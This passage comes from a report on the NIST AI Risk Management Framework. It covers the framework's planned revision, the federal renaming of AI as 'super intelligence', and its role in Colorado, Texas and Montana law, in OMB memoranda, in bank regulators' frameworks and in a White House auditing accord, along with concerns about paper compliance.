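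A supporter of the change could say that NIST should ask whether testers are competent, without considering their demographics. A firm with four employees can't do much about its demographics anyway. But NIST argued in 2023 that people in a diverse team share their assumptions more openly, which helps them find problems. In the hiring example, a colleague who had taken time off to raise children might have questioned the rule about career breaks before the trial began.

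The firm would have found the problem without her because it compared pass rates under MEASURE 2.11, so cutting the references to demographic diversity would probably do modest damage if NIST keeps the fairness outcomes. Removing those outcomes too would be much more serious, because the firm could then follow every remaining subcategory without comparing the two groups. The instruction doesn't call for that, but "equity" is loose enough that an editor could take it to cover fairness.

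The case for removing MEASURE 2.12 is weaker. A company might want to know how much electricity its models use because it pays for the electricity, whatever its managers think about climate change.

These deletions are also open to a procedural objection, because they began with an instruction from the White House rather than the kind of public consultation that shaped version 1.0. An elected administration can set priorities for its agencies, and NIST can still ask for comments on a draft. The objection will be stronger if NIST publishes the changes without seeking them.

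Even small edits would need care. GOVERN 3 heads two subcategories, and the second, GOVERN 3.2, is about who oversees AI systems, not workforce diversity, so NIST would have to write a new heading for it. If NIST deleted MEASURE 2.12 and renumbered, MEASURE 2.13 would become 2.12, and existing crosswalks, policies and contracts would point to the wrong outcome. Rewording a subcategory would avoid this, although crosswalks that quote the old wording would need correcting. One of them is the *ISO/IEC 42005 to NIST AI RMF Crosswalk* (2025) from INCITS, a US committee on information technology standards. NIST lists it with a date of 14 August 2025, three weeks after the Action Plan, and it still includes "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in the GOVERN 3 heading.

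### Where the revision stands

NIST has confirmed on its website that it is revising the framework. Its slides for its advisory committee, dated 27 March 2026, list a "Revised NIST AI RMF" as upcoming work, with no date. More than sixteen months after the Action Plan, there is still no sign of a public draft. Deleting a few phrases should not take that long, so NIST may be planning a wider revision or may have put other work first. The slides list over 25 Action Plan items that name the agency. Version 1.0, including all its passages on diversity and the environment, remains the current text until NIST publishes a revision.

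While NIST was working on this change of wording, President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies are to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead. The new term applies to all AI, including a simple hiring screen, and does not indicate how capable a system is. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, so Congress's mandate for a framework on trustworthy artificial intelligence still stands as written.

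NIST began using the term almost at once. By 30 September it had rewritten its AI programme's web page and was updating its other communications. New publications also use the term. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against machine learning that refers throughout to "SI systems" and "agentic SI", with comments due by 18 December. Older documents use it inconsistently. The Cyber SI Profile has its new name, but the draft that people commented on still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

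The renaming doesn't seem to have reached the AI RMF. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page the agency retitled after the order, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" and the infrastructure concept note under their old names. The programme's contact list includes both an "SI Standards Team" and a "NIST AI RMF Team". NIST has not announced whether the revised framework will keep its name, so a search for a draft may need both terms.

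## Use by companies, states and federal agencies, 2023 to 2026

The AI RMF has no legal force of its own, but legislators and regulators can attach legal consequences to following it. At least three states have named NIST's guidance in statutes, and federal agencies have used parts of it for their own AI systems. So far a private company gains only a small legal advantage from following the framework, and there is little evidence about whether doing so makes AI systems more trustworthy.

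### State laws

| Law | Role of NIST's guidance | Who must prove compliance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Benchmark for a required risk programme, and part of a defence | The company | Never took effect |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | Condition for one version of a defence | The statute does not specify | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Montana SB 212 (2025) | Guidance that some infrastructure operators must consider | Not applicable, as there is no defence | In force |

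Colorado's 2024 Act required companies to run a risk management programme if they used "high-risk" AI systems, which make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The AI RMF was one benchmark for judging whether the programme was reasonable.

The framework was also part of a defence against the state's attorney general. To use this defence, a company would have had to prove both that it had found and fixed its violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework at least as strict.

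Companies never had a chance to use this defence because Colorado replaced the original Act before it took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Legislators had moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026, and the law drew a federal legal challenge and criticism from industry, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The new law starts on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

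Colorado's replacement for its AI Act has no duty of reasonable care and requires no annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It also drops the required risk management programme, which had made the AI RMF a legal benchmark. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the new governance requirements as "None", but suggests that companies consider keeping an inventory of their AI systems, which GOVERN 1.6 could help with.

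Texas is the state where following NIST's guidance can help a defendant now. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the codified text of HB 149, a court may not find a company liable if it discovers its own violation through any of the following:

- feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred;
- testing, including adversarial testing;
- following guidelines from state agencies;
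- an internal review process, if the company "substantially complies" with the latest Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk management framework.

Law firms disagree about the last item. DLA Piper (2025) presents substantial compliance as a safe harbour in its own right, while Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* presents it as a condition attached to self-discovery. The second reading fits the text better, because the condition appears in a list of ways to discover a violation and the words "an internal review process" would be redundant if compliance alone were enough.

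On that reading the profile adds little, because a company that finds a violation by attacking its own system has the same defence even if it has never used a NIST document. Texas also presumes that every company used reasonable care, whether or not it follows a framework, and the other side must rebut this. The statute doesn't specify who must prove self-discovery, so a careful company would assume that it has the burden of proof and keep dated records of its reviews.

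The defence also fits oddly with Texas's rules on fixing violations. The attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and can't sue if the company cures the violation within that time and documents how. A company that reaches court has therefore usually missed the deadline or committed a violation it can't cure, for which the penalty is $80,000 to $200,000. Unlike Colorado's defence, which required a fix, the Texas defence doesn't mention one. Its wording seems to allow judges to excuse a company that found a violation and ignored it, though they may be reluctant to do so.

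Many AI failures would never reach this stage, because the Texas prohibitions depend heavily on intent. Suppose group B in the earlier hiring example were women. In its first trial, the screen passed them at 0.67 times the men's rate, but in Texas such a disparity is not enough by itself to show intent to discriminate, so the firm probably wouldn't need a defence under HB 149. If an applicant sued under federal employment law instead, the Texas defence would not apply.

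Texas legislators also tied the defence to the "most recent version" of the profile. If NIST revises the profile, the Texas benchmark will change without a vote by the legislature, and companies will have to check their old compliance work against the new text. The AI RMF would probably qualify as another nationally recognised framework, which matters for a system that doesn't generate content, like the hiring screen.

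Montana's narrower law covers AI systems that control critical infrastructure facilities. A company that deploys such a system must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers the AI RMF, an ISO standard or another recognised framework, but it gets no special protection for considering one.

### Federal agencies

President Biden gave the framework its strongest federal backing in an executive order of 30 October 2023. He told NIST to write a companion for generative AI, which became the Generative AI Profile. He also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies manage their work, to set minimum practices for government use of AI, some of them derived from the AI RMF.

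OMB memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, required federal agencies using AI that affected people's rights or safety to assess its impact, test it in realistic conditions and monitor it. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. NIST recommends several of these practices to companies but does not require them.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". The AI RMF survived because Congress had required it by statute, which a president can't revoke.

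OMB also kept much of its memorandum when it replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, which applies to "high-impact" AI. Agencies must still test systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. OMB dropped the separate duties to assess and mitigate discrimination. The remaining duties closely match outcomes in the Core, including MAP 5.1 on impacts, MEASURE 2.4 on monitoring and MEASURE 3.3 on appeals, but this doesn't prove that the AI RMF is still their source, since testing and monitoring are ordinary parts of risk management.

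OMB's companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, has agencies write requirements for testing, monitoring and data into contracts. A supplier can offer its AI RMF records as evidence, but not a NIST certificate, because NIST doesn't issue any. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies not to use models with "ideological biases or social agendas". A supplier's work on MEASURE 2.11, which covers fairness and bias, would not necessarily satisfy that order, because the two use "bias" in different senses.

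### Bank regulators

ABA Banking Journal (2026) describes the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework as a "retooling" of NIST's framework. A group of financial executives, federal and state regulators and others developed it, and the Treasury Department released it in February 2026. It consists of a questionnaire on how far a firm has adopted AI, a matrix of risks and controls, a guidebook and a reference guide to control objectives. Its specific controls give a bank more direction than the Core's general outcomes do.

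On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its own framework that its examiners may use when they assess a bank's AI. In the executive summary and the outline of the framework's six "pillars", the OCC refers to banks' existing risk practices and to its own bulletin on model risk, but does not mention NIST or the AI RMF.

The NIST and OCC frameworks still cover many of the same topics, such as human oversight, suppliers, testing and monitoring. NIST wants organisations to determine and document their risk tolerance, whereas the OCC does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI. A bank could satisfy both by applying its general limits on credit or operational losses to its AI systems.

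The OCC is more specific about agents. It suggests that a bank could classify a system's risk by the potential consequences, how much power the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A bank may also record who can invoke an agent, which data it can reach and when a person must step in. These suggestions provide some of the detail on agents that critics find missing from the AI RMF.

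The OCC's document is not binding either. It sets no enforceable standards or new regulatory expectations, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An examiner's questions may still influence a bank more than NIST's suggestions do, because the examiner works for the bank's supervisor.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of checks on frontier models, the most capable AI models. Companies are to set internal controls, have an internal team check them, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight.

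The White House published deadlines on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to form internal teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

There is no sign yet that these standards will draw on the AI RMF. Neither Mascellino's account of the four layers nor Stan's list of deadlines mentions NIST, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop the standards themselves. They could easily use the framework, since board oversight fits under Govern and checking the controls fits under Measure. The accord is stricter than the framework about using outside assessors, since MEASURE 1.3 lets a company rely on its own staff if they did not help to build the system.

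The auditors will need standards to audit against. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company or what makes an assessor independent. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments that differ greatly in rigour. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. If each company also writes its own standards, an auditor could find that all six comply without learning which has the safest models.

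### What companies report

Microsoft used the four functions in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* of May 2024 to explain how it builds generative AI products. Google described how it governs, maps, measures and manages risk in its *Responsible AI Progress Report* of February 2025. It also reported that an outside evaluation had rated Google Cloud AI "mature" in its readiness for the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001.

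The framework has no maturity scale, so a rating of "mature" can't come from it. To know what the rating means, a customer would need to see the evaluator's scale and the evidence behind the score.

Google and Microsoft both had programmes of this kind before version 1.0. Google published its AI principles in 2018, and Microsoft released the second version of its Responsible AI Standard in June 2022. The NIST framework gave them a useful common way to describe their work to customers and regulators, but their reports don't show which decisions it changed.

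The number of other companies using the framework is hard to count because NIST keeps no register of users and a company may adopt as few of the 72 subcategories as it likes. If the only survey question were "Do you use the AI RMF?", a bank that had worked through all 72 and a start-up that had copied four headings into a policy could both answer yes. A more useful survey would cover which outcomes a company had achieved, for which systems, and whether the work had ever stopped a launch.

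### Does the framework improve trustworthiness?

In version 1.0, NIST promised future evaluations of the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in the trustworthiness of AI systems. It does not appear to have published one in the almost four years since. NIST also encouraged users to check periodically whether the framework had improved their risk management, but they don't have to publish the results.

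A good evaluation of the framework would be difficult because companies choose whether to adopt it, and careful companies are probably more likely to do so. If their systems cause fewer incidents, the framework may not be the reason. Researchers could follow similar systems before and after adoption, or help a random selection of willing companies adopt the framework earlier than the rest. They would need to measure results such as error rates, gaps between groups and harm to users, because counting policies would show only that companies had written them.

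The closest useful evidence concerns New York City's Local Law 144. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to notify applicants and publish an independent bias audit, which compares selection rates between groups much as the invented hiring firm did. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and applicant notices from 13.

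Those numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Employers have discretion over whether their tools fall within the law's scope, so an outsider can't tell a violation from a legitimate exemption. The study did not test the AI RMF, but it gives some reason for pessimism about it, because NIST leaves companies even more discretion and no subcategory requires them to publish an audit.

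### Paper compliance

Critics of voluntary frameworks worry about paper compliance, in which a company produces the right documents without making its systems any safer. The AI RMF is vulnerable to this because companies choose which subcategories to apply and set their own thresholds. Legal incentives could make the problem worse. A Texas company wants to show substantial compliance, which the statute doesn't define, and buying a set of template policies is cheaper than rebuilding a model. Outside audits don't necessarily solve this. Desai describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

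Defenders of the framework can reply that even a company that follows it reluctantly creates records that others may later use against it. In Texas, for example, the attorney general can demand information about an AI system after a consumer files a complaint on the attorney general's website. A company that had followed the Core would already have much of that information.

| What the Texas attorney general may request | Where the Core covers it |
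|---|---|
| Purpose, intended use and deployment context | MAP 1.1 |
| Metrics for evaluating performance | MEASURE 1.1 |
| Known limitations | MEASURE 2.5 |
| Monitoring and safeguards after deployment | MEASURE 2.4 and MANAGE 4.1 |

If the second hiring firm recorded its floor of 0.60 and its ratio of 0.67, an investigator could ask what alternatives it considered and whether managers knew why group B was failing. Without those records, the investigator would have to reconstruct the trial from any old data the firm still had. Shared terms also help, because an investigator can ask two companies for their MEASURE 2.11 results and expect both to understand the request.

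This is a good reply, but records that help an investigator also create legal risk for the company, so its lawyers may advise against running the test at all. Because the framework is voluntary, the company can follow that advice. The Texas defence gives companies a slight incentive to test because it rewards those that discover their own violations, but it applies only to violations of that one statute.

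The records are also of little use unless someone has the power and a reason to demand them. In Texas the process begins with a complaint, and the statute requires government agencies and health care providers, but not private employers, to tell people that they are dealing with AI. An applicant the screen rejected might never learn that software was involved, and so would have no reason to complain.
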